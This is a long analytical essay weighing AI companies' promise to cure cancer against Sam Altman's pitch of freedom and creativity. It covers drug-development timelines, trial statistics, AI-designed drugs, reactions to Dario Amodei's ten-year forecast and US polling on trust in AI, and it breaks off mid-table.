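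Cancer's death toll supports her argument. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that cancer killed 9.7 million people in 2022. If the 95% cut that Amodei thought possible came a year later than it could have, roughly nine million more people would die. Amodei also has personal reasons to worry about delay. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei became emotional when he spoke about his father's death from an illness that became far more curable within a few years.

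This reply defeats the claim that no material benefit could ever make up for a loss of control. People often give up control for their health. A patient under anaesthetic can't object to anything the surgeon does, and few people think that surgery is serfdom. But the patient chose the operation for herself, and once she wakes up she can find another surgeon or sue the first one. If the public hands the future to a few companies, the decision binds people who refused and people not yet born, and it may be irreversible.

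A patient's desperation is a good reason to hurry with the cure, but it doesn't justify letting the supplier choose the terms, because she would probably agree to anything. Most societies don't let a surgeon demand a dying patient's house in an emergency, even though she might well agree that her life is worth more than a house. They make the surgeon treat her for a reasonable fee. The public could likewise insist on getting the cures without giving up control, unless the cures required that, and nobody has shown that they do.

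Even very ill people sometimes want more than the best chance of recovery. Altman told Swisher that he would prefer a human doctor even if he knew that an AI doctor performed better, and that the doctor's humanness had mattered a great deal to him during a serious illness of his own. This is one man's preference, and he was thinking of human contact rather than political power, but it suggests that he would apply his principle to himself.

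The patient's reply also applies to safety, where it is harder for Altman to answer. The people he describes want restrictions because they fear that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone. If survival is a condition of freedom, preventing such a disaster could justify giving up some liberty at least as well as curing cancer could. Altman can't dismiss this fear, because he says he shares it. According to Huxiu, his alternative is to release AI into the real world, report what goes wrong and keep correcting it. He thinks OpenAI's experience with a billion ChatGPT users shows that this works.

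The method is sensible for mistakes that people can recover from, such as the scams and hacks that Altman asked the world to accept in October. If people lose control of a superintelligence, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake, and a billion people using ChatGPT safely is weak evidence about that risk. The October request, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, also resembles the bargain Altman ridicules in that the people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to it.

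## What AI can and cannot yet do against cancer

Altman's objection to the bargain would stand even if every cure arrived on time. But the bargain is much less tempting if the cures are thirty years away than if they are five, and how soon they arrive depends on the biology of cancer and on how long it takes to test a drug in people.

### Why there is no single cure to find

Cancer is a family of more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply when they shouldn't. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* puts five-year survival in the United States at 70% for all cancers combined, around 95% for testicular cancer and 13% for pancreatic cancer. Patients with the same type of cancer also differ. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, the physician Emilia Javorsky explained that cancer involves the immune system and the blood supply, and that different things happen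 in different parts of one tumour.

Tumours also evolve under treatment. Suppose one cell in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. A tumour the size of a grape has roughly a billion cells, so about a hundred will survive the drug and can grow back. If one cell in ten million resists a second drug that works in an unrelated way, only one in a hundred trillion resists both, and the tumour probably contains no such cell. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic et al., 2013) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of melanoma, but found that the combination fails if a single mutation defeats both drugs.

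Some lung tumours, for example, depend on a mutated growth protein called EGFR, and drugs that block it shrink most of them. The tumours usually start growing again after about a year, and in roughly half of patients the cause is a further mutation, T790M. AstraZeneca designed the drug osimertinib to work despite T790M, and it does, until the tumour develops another form of resistance.

Osimertinib is a good treatment, but it rarely cures advanced lung cancer. A treatment only has to help, for example by shrinking a tumour or adding months of life. A patient in remission has few or no signs of cancer, but it may still come back. A cure means the cancer never comes back, which doctors can confirm only by waiting. Pan and colleagues (2017) followed women with a common type of breast cancer who had no sign of disease after five years of hormone treatment. Over the next 15 years, the cancer returned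 elsewhere in the body in 10% to 41% of them, depending on how advanced it was at diagnosis.

Some promises about AI are more modest than a cure. Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most* (2025) reports that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, hoped two new machines could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years. Most patients with one type of leukaemia already control it with a daily pill. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded programme that matches cancer patients to treatments, told Fortune that AI and big data could make a massive dent in cancer in eight years, but that AI alone won't solve it. He expected that doctors could match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. Patients whose tumours respond to no existing drug would need new drugs designed for them individually, which he did not expect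 by 2030.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on. AI can search genetic data and millions of papers for promising targets much faster than people can. But a target is unproven until a drug aimed at it has helped patients, which usually takes years.

Chemists then need a molecule that affects the target, and AI has probably changed this step the most. Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that the biotech company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate for a lung disease. The industry model in *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) allowed four and a half years for the same work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has helped many chemists by predicting the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could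 help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis acknowledges this is only one part of making a medicine. The molecule must also work as intended and avoid harmful side effects.

Laboratory and animal tests come next. Javorsky thinks AI is doing a great job of predicting which new compounds will be toxic, because it can learn from large libraries of compounds whose effects in people are already known. But researchers still have to give the drug to animals and wait to see whether it harms them, and manufacturers have to work out how to make it to a standard suitable for human use.

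Even then most drugs fail in people. About 92% of all drugs that enter human trials fail to win approval, including many that were safe but didn't work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry, cites an analysis in which 92% of the drugs that work in animals turn out to be toxic in humans (Marcus, in *F Cancer*), which is probably a misstatement of that overall failure rate.

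Trials in people have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, who in cancer trials are nearly always patients, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works. Phase 3 usually compares it with the best existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. AI is already helping with the paperwork. Buntz (2026) reports that Anthropic announced tools in January that help draft trial plans, and Constantin quotes its founders as telling investors that the time to write trial reports can fall "from months to minutes". AI can also search medical records for suitable patients. But those patients still have to enrol and take the drug for months, and software can't shorten the wait to see whether their cancer gets worse.

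Finally, a regulator reviews the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review most new drugs within ten months and urgent ones within six, after a two-month check that the application is complete. AI could shorten the review a little.

### How much time faster discovery would save

Clinical trials limit how much AI can shorten drug development by speeding up the work that comes before them. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4.5 years before trials, 6.5 in trials and 1 in review. If AI made the work before trials ten times faster, the total would fall only to about 8 years. Even if that work took almost no time, trials and review would still take 7.5 years.

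The remaining wait is longer when estimated from published averages. Paul and colleagues assumed 5.5 years from target to first trial, including animal tests. The trade group BIO and its partners calculated averages for the later stages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

| | Before trials | In trials | Review | Total | Total if the first part is ten times faster |
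|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 1 year | 12 years | About 8 years |
| Published averages, all diseases | 5.5 years | 9.2 years | 1.3 years | 16 years | About 11 years |

Cancer drugs can reach the market much faster than this. Osimertinib won US approval in November 2015, less than three years after the first patient took it, because it clearly shrank tumours that had stopped responding to other drugs. The FDA let AstraZeneca sell it on that evidence while a larger trial continued.

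If the success rate rose, more of the drugs that companies test would work, though no particular drug would reach patients sooner. Suppose companies start trials of 100 cancer drugs a year and 5 of them win approval. With the 12-year timetable above, making the start ten times faster would give patients about 20 extra drugs over the next 25 years, because four years' worth of drugs would arrive early. Doubling the success rate of newly started projects instead would give them about 65 extra, although none would arrive in the first 12 years. These figures leave out the extra candidates that cheap discovery would produce, but those would need patients and money for their trials too.

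Of every 1,000 cancer drugs that enter Phase 1 trials, 488 advance to Phase 2, 120 to Phase 3 and 57 to regulatory review, and regulators approve 53, according to BIO's figures. Three-quarters of the drugs that reach Phase 2 fail there, often because they were aimed at the wrong target. If AI raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 25% to 49%, the number of approved drugs would double to about 105, provided success rates at later stages stayed the same.

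AI could plausibly help researchers choose better drug targets. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported their target, and AI is good at searching genetic data. The early record of AI-discovered drugs is encouraging but limited. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 such drugs in Phase 1, far better than usual. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with an average of about 29% across all diseases. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well by luck roughly a third of the time.

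An approved drug also isn't necessarily a cure. Fojo and colleagues (2014) found a median survival gain of 2.1 months for the 71 drugs that the FDA approved for solid tumours between 2002 and 2014. Another hundred drugs like these would help many people but wouldn't bring us much closer to ending cancer.

### What AI-designed treatments have done so far

The best evidence from patients comes from a drug for another disease. Insilico's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually destroys the lungs. AI helped choose both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. Xu and colleagues reported a Phase 2 trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. For 12 weeks, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules, without knowing which. On average, the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres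 more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

This is a good result, especially since patients with this disease normally get worse. But the trial was mainly meant to test safety, and the groups were so small that the true gain on the highest dose could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

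Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had taken the drug on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The project began around 2019, so if that forecast is right, a drug that AI helped discover in 18 months will have taken about ten years to reach pharmacies.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done with specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In lab tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, and UA.News put the share of designs that worked at about 11%. At that rate, a chemist who orders a few dozen proteins can expect several to bind.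 However, a protein that binds to its target in a dish may do nothing useful in the body, or may do harm.

Several cancer drugs developed partly with AI are in human trials. Probably the most advanced is Relay Therapeutics' zovegalisib, for breast cancers with a mutation in a protein called PI3Kα. Relay used machine learning along with long computer simulations of how the protein moves, so calling the drug AI-designed somewhat overstates AI's role. In an early trial, patients whose cancer had already progressed on other treatment typically went 10.3 months before it grew again, but the trial had no comparison group. In 2025 Relay began a Phase 3 trial comparing zovegalisib with an existing drug.

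Others are further behind. Recursion and Iambic Therapeutics have taken AI-designed cancer drugs into early trials, and Iambic raised $150 million from investors in its stock market flotation (Bell, 2026, *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*). Schrödinger, which designs molecules with physics simulations and machine learning, stopped developing a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after concluding that it had contributed to two patients' deaths in a Phase 1 trial. No Phase 3 trial has yet shown that any of these drugs helps cancer patients live longer.

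### The argument over Amodei's video

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors in which Amodei gave a timeline of "I think, less than a decade" for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. He added that if people do this right, they could create an "age of miracles".

Amodei's 2024 essay had been more careful. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay set a different goal for each disease. Anthropic's founders also hedged in their letter to investors, writing that AI would "potentially" cure such diseases. The company's own medical work is at an early stage. Ramesh reports that in late October it had research partnerships with six organisations and some drug programmes of its own, partly for rare childhood diseases, and that most of this work was still preclinical.

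Doctors objected within hours. Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, accepted that AI could bring benefits against these diseases but said that doing it in ten years was impossible. According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026), he wondered whether people like Amodei know nothing about medicine or are deliberately misleading the public. Melinda Chu, a physician at Saint Louis University who studies medical AI, thought that Amodei wanted to create excitement about the flotation, and saw no sign that Anthropic itself would contribute anything meaningful. Her criticism of Anthropic's contribution is a little harsh, given the drug programmes, but anyone making a video to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate.

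Marcus (2026) collected many of the other reactions in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei’s*, including several from people who like AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who described himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health, thought the goal could not be reached in ten years. Rod Wong, a doctor who called himself an AI bull, expected much shorter timelines but pointed to required steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the regulator.

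Their main objection was how long new drugs take to reach patients. One commenter calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken a median of 10 years from the first human test to FDA approval, and a mean of 14. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a precision oncology company, estimated that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they do with HIV.

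Others thought there was too little data. Rich Law estimated that data exists for less than 1% of biology, and expected AI to produce a few better drugs slightly faster. He also estimated that testing drugs in patients would take five to eight years. If that is right, drugs would have to enter trials no later than about 2031 to meet Amodei's deadline.

Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, made both objections. He thought it would be amazing if Amodei's prediction came true, but unlikely, because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and proof from randomised human trials takes the longest. He expects steady, incremental progress. Ricks had expressed doubts about AI curing cancer in March, as Angelo (2026) reported. He complained then, in remarks Marcus quotes in *F Cancer*, that AI models learn from human language rather than the language of chemistry,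 physics and biology, and aren't particularly good at questions in those fields. That complaint looks weaker now that a general-purpose model has designed proteins that bind, though this doesn't weaken his point about human trials.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a working drug. This is useful evidence about what those companies could do alone, but Ramesh gives no date for the tests, and AI has improved so fast that a result from even two years ago would tell us little. When Leiden called the forecasts "complete BS," he was talking about the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years, which is bolder than Amodei's.

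Marcus compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. Several people he quotes did the same, and the journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the difference was. The difference is fairly clear. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors about technology she said already worked, whereas Amodei made a forecast and qualified it with "I think". A forecast can still be irresponsible, and investors or patients who took this one literally would probably be disappointed. Marcus made a plainer and better objection when he wrote that cancer is more than one disease and that eradicating it will take more than a decade.

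### Javorsky's case against waiting for superintelligence

Most of the doctors disputed a date, but Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, a long essay from earlier in 2026, disputes the idea that a lack of intelligence holds medicine back. Like Amodei, who has shares to sell, she has an interest in the debate, because she runs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Her father died of cancer more than ten years ago, and when she checked the medical literature, she found that survival with his disease had hardly improved since.

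The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* names the limits she considers more important: the complexity of biology, the quality of the data and the incentives of the people involved. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she explained the first by saying that biology has no known rules for AI to start from, as physics and mathematics do. She thinks that even computers covering the whole earth couldn't simulate one minute of a person's biology from physics.

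AI is already good at some medical tasks for which there is plenty of data. It can find breast cancer on mammograms because radiologists have labelled huge numbers of them. But nobody has made the measurements needed to answer many questions about tumours, and a better model can't make up for the missing data.

She gives two examples of bad incentives that a superintelligent chemist wouldn't have helped with. Doctors must use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, so developers earn little profit from them. The cancer drug tanespimycin was hard to produce and its patent had little time left, so further investment made little financial sense.

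Her historical argument is weaker. She says approvals of new treatments have stayed flat even though there are more trained scientists than laboratories can support and medical knowledge, by some estimates, now doubles in 73 days, compared with 50 years in the 1950s. The 73-day figure is Peter Densen's 2011 forecast for 2020, and it refers to the amount of medical information, most of which nobody has time to read. An optimist could say that this is why medicine needs AI. Approvals have also risen over the longer run. The FDA's drug centre approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2009 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024.

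Javorsky's last objection is about money. She says companies will spend more than $540 billion in 2026 on superintelligence and its infrastructure, while the National Cancer Institute gets $7.2 billion. She fears that AI is drawing capital away from biotech, where venture funding is at a ten-year low. The comparison is not quite fair, because drug companies spend far more on cancer than the institute does, and few investors in data centres would otherwise have funded oncology. But governments also consider the hope of future cures when they set budgets, and it would be a bad mistake to cut cancer research in the belief that AI will soon solve the problem.

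She wants more money for specialised AI tools, such as those that predict toxicity or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour, and for getting discoveries out of the laboratory faster. Marcus agrees with most of this but thinks she underrates the importance of better algorithms. In his view, beating cancer will take both a different system for developing drugs and AI that reasons much better about biology.

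### The optimists' reply

The best answer to the objection about trials is in Amodei's 2024 essay. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. A drug that works very well can get through trials much faster.

The statistics support him. Researchers who compare survival in two equal groups need to observe roughly 31/(ln *h*)² deaths, where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. This allows a 5% risk of a false positive and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. They need about 630 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by 20% (*h* = 0.8), but fewer than 40 if it cuts the rate by 60%.

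One such drug is dostarlimab, an immune therapy. Cercek and colleagues (2022) gave it to patients with an uncommon genetic form of rectal cancer, and the tumour disappeared in all of the first 12 to finish treatment. AI played no part in that success, but if it found such drugs for many other cancers, the averages in the table above would be a poor guide.

When a drug has a large effect, it can shorten the wait for approval much more than the wait for proof of a cure. Doctors still need about five years to learn whether most of those patients stay well that long, and longer for cancers that can return after 15 years. A trial of a drug to prevent cancer can't show whether it works until some of the healthy participants get cancer. Meeting Amodei's deadline would also require hundreds of such successes, because each of these drugs works only in a narrow group of patients.

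Some optimists hope to replace much of the testing in people. A commenter on *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a superintelligence couldn't run long human trials in the usual way, but thinks it could instead learn from trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips or simulate biology from first principles. The chips seem a reasonable approach, since they would supply some of the missing data. Javorsky considers the simulation infeasible, and regulators would need to see it correctly predict the results of many ordinary trials before they trusted it to replace one.

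Optimists can also point to AI's recent achievements. It proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the preceding six months. Many experts would have called that impossible a few years ago, so an expert's "impossible" now deserves less weight. There are signs of progress in biology too. Mion reported that in September Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October, and a researcher who had worked in Copenhagen said a team there had already made essentially the same finding.

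This record is strong evidence that AI will get very good at the parts of drug development that consist of thinking. It is much weaker evidence about trials. Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as they have it, sometimes by computer within minutes, but finding out whether a cancer drug damages the liver after two years requires testing it in patients, however good AI becomes at mathematics.

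Amodei could be wrong about the decade and still be right about the value of speed. Fortune (2025) reports that the cure rate for his father's illness rose from about half to roughly 95% within three or four years of his father's death in 2006. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that he spoke of it again on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In the illustrative timetable, AI saves four years, about as long as his father would have had to wait for the higher cure rate.

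## Whether the promise wins public trust

Altman called the offer of cures in exchange for autonomy a terrible sales pitch, which is a claim about how the public will react. Surveys can test part of this claim, since pollsters have asked whether people welcome AI in medicine, whether they expect it to help or harm creativity, and how much they trust AI companies. But Altman was mocking the combined offer, and people may want the cure without the loss of power. He also twice called his version of the pitch a caricature, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

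### The general mood

Americans are wary of AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that all used random samples, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In late June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

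Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Of the 2,140 adults polled between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports similar results from February, when 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". Someone who firmly believed that faster AI meant an earlier cure for cancer would have a good reason to want AI to speed up, but very few Americans want faster AI.

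People in most other countries feel more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup and Microsoft polled. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). A Gallup scientist told Gault that several other Western countries, including Canada, the Netherlands and the UK, also ranked near the top for worry about AI. Altman may therefore be generalising from American reactions, and Shamani's Indian audience might respond well to a pitch that fails in Michigan.

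### Medicine is the most popular promise

The most useful survey for judging Altman's choice of message is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, because it asked separately about AI's impact on 13 areas over the next ten years. The pollsters asked about some areas in February and March (1,330 adults) and others in June and July (1,320 adults), so small differences between the two sets of answers mean little. The differences between medicine and all the other areas, however, are large.

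| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | Feb–Mar |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | Feb–Mar |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | Jun–Jul |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | Feb–Mar |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% | Feb–Mar |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% | Feb–Mar |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | Jun–Jul |
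| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | Jun–Jul |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where more people expected AI to help than to harm. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about it, at 57% each. People who had not used AI in the past month were still slightly more positive than negative about medicine (31% to 27%), while even the heaviest users were more negative than positive about the creative arts (41% to 29%).

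This counts against Altman's choice of message. If he wants to talk about the benefit Americans find easiest to believe in, he should talk about medicine, not creativity.

The answers were no better for Altman when Pew asked about people's own abilities than when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about "Movies, music, and other creative arts". He could object that Annenberg's question was about the wrong kind of creativity, since someone who dislikes computer-generated songs may still expect AI to help them write their own. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% thought it would make them better. For making difficult decisions, which is close to what Altman means by independence, the figures were 40% and 19%. In the same survey,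 about two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines.

Anthropic (2026) also asked Americans what they hope for, in a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second at 36%. Anthropic benefits from this result. YouGov also uses a panel of volunteers, a method Roser excluded from his comparison because it can produce badly biased samples. But the result agrees with Annenberg's, which came from a university survey of a random sample.

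The second most popular hope gives Altman's promise some support, because a person who can use a computer by voice or read a menu without help has gained practical independence. But the second most common fear, shared by 56%, was "cognitive dependency", in which people lose the ability to think for themselves. This fear is mostly about the future, since only about a fifth of those who had it would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow. Still, Altman is promising more independence to a public that largely expects AI to reduce it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more adults expect AI to have a negative than a positive effect on them personally.

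Enthusiasm for medical AI has limits too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans saw benefits for medical advances, but the university's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found them divided about AI's impact on health care. They may not have changed their minds, since "medical advances" suggests a new drug, whereas "health care" could suggest an insurer's software turning down a claim.

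Altman can reasonably argue that a message needs to change minds. Telling people that AI will help medicine may achieve little if most already think so, while persuading them that it could make them freer would remove one of their main worries. He is also right that people care about control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide who gets priority for a medical procedure without human supervision.

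These people want to limit what AI decides, but that doesn't mean they expect using it to give them more freedom. Altman's message appeals to something people value but don't believe AI will give them, so it is harder to convince them of than the promise of cures. It could achieve more, though, if people came to believe it.

### Wanting the cure and distrusting the company

The hope that AI will advance medicine is popular, but it doesn't seem to make people like AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 17% expected its overall impact on the United States to be positive. Only 21% supported building data centres in their area, and 49% were opposed. By July opposition had risen to 61%, although people's view of AI's overall impact had barely changed. Altman told his audience in Michigan that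 a data centre might be where cancer gets cured, but many Americans can evidently expect AI to help medical research and still oppose a data centre near their homes.

The surveys also provide a partial check of Amodei's claim in August that most people find the cancer promise deceptive. In mid-May, YouGov polled 2,064 adults for CBS News about several possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. A sizeable majority thought scientific and medical advances were one reason, so most Americans apparently don't regard the medical aim as a sham. But larger majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers.

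That is fairly close to the situation Altman caricatures, in which companies pursue both cures and power, and it suggests that he understands the suspicion well. But the respondents were judging AI companies in general, which includes his own, the best known of them.

Trust in AI companies is low. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A new message from these companies, whether about cancer or freedom, would have to overcome this distrust.

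When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answers were making AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Independent watchdogs with real power were chosen by 29%. Respondents could choose three answers, so the other 71% don't necessarily oppose watchdogs. The results suggest that many people want some way to hold the companies to account, which a slogan about curing cancer doesn't provide. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* found broad support for regulation, but little trust in either technology companies or governments to carry it out well on their own.

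None of these surveys asked whether people would accept cures in return for giving up their say over the future, so Altman's verdict on that trade is still only a plausible guess. The surveys also didn't ask about Amodei's forecasts. A respondent who expects AI to help medical research a little counts towards Annenberg's 57%, even if she thinks the promise to end cancer in ten years is nonsense.

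### Testing one message against another

An experiment could compare the two pitches by randomly assigning people to read about curing diseases, about freedom and creativity, or about something unrelated to AI, and then asking them how much they trust AI companies. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in trust would probably come from the message. The surveys above measured existing opinions, so they can't show that either pitch would change them.

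In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, describe three experiments in which they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

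This partly supports Altman, because it shows that alarming messages can make people more worried. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about risks rather than trust in companies, and they didn't compare a message about cures with one about freedom. A person can also become more worried about a technology while placing more trust in the company that warned them.

### Did the industry frighten its own customers?

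Altman thinks the industry has talked too much about disaster. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he complained to Senra that people building AI say there is "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and then race ahead because otherwise the bad guys will do it first. He said others announce that half of all jobs will disappear within a year and hope everyone will be all right. He said this makes AI seem "really scary". The Free Press Journal reports that he also faulted the industry for not explaining how to reduce the downsides.

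Altman has done some of what he criticizes, though he did include the whole field in his criticism. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Free Press Journal notes that he has also sent mixed signals about work: in some interviews this year he forecast that whole categories of jobs would disappear, and in another he said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a job apocalypse.

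The timing of the shift in public mood is consistent with his theory but doesn't prove it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has stayed close to that level since. The extinction statement came out during those eight months, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT had launched just before. Many people were using a chatbot for the first time and may have drawn their own conclusions about their jobs.

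The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey at the end of 2025, at 64%, while a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. But when Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since people are more likely to agree with a worry that a pollster names than to pick it from a list of 20. Part of it may reflect a real rise in concern. Gault points out that Americans had spent months hearing AI insiders warn of the end of all life on Earth and seeing news stories about AI systems breaking out of their restrictions.

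Fear of losing work is more widespread and still growing. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. When Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years, the share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. Company warnings may have contributed to this, but graduates who can't find a first job have reason to worry without them.

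Even if the warnings did most of the damage, that wouldn't mean the companies should have kept quiet. A drug company has to list serious side effects on the packet even though this puts some patients off. If the head of an AI company believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, the people who would die in it are entitled to know, even though the news is bad for sales. He shouldn't give that figure if he doesn't believe it, because that would be dishonest.

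Altman's request for better explanations of the benefits and the remedies is compatible with full disclosure. But the executives he imitates are frightening partly because they predict a catastrophe and then race towards it, and describing AI more cheerfully wouldn't change that.

Anthropic's *Hard questions*, part of a public campaign, acknowledges fears that AI will take people's jobs, devalue creative work and weaken their ability to think for themselves. It introduces a film in which members of the public describe their hopes and concerns. The campaign is still advertising, and a sceptic might find it more manipulative than a promise to cure cancer. But it does mention creativity and independence, the two subjects of Altman's message, as things people are afraid of losing.

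## Altman's alternative purpose for AI: freedom, creativity and control

Altman made a very similar complaint about cancer in English, in the Cheeky Pint episode of 29 October. He repeated to the host, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that the industry explains AI's benefits badly. He then imagined an ordinary listener who hears that AI may cure cancer someday and make things cheaper, but who expects to have no job and "no ability to have control, or choice, or freedom of my future". Khabar Agency's Arabic report also pairs cancer with cheap goods, which makes it more likely that the agency paraphrased him fairly.

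Altman's alternative is roughly the opposite of what this listener fears. But freedom, creativity and control are vague enough that almost any outcome could count as success. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, made them a little more definite by promising to help people achieve their goals and to give users as much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can. Together with his interviews, this suggests three claims that evidence could count against:

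| Aim | Claim | How AI should bring it about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
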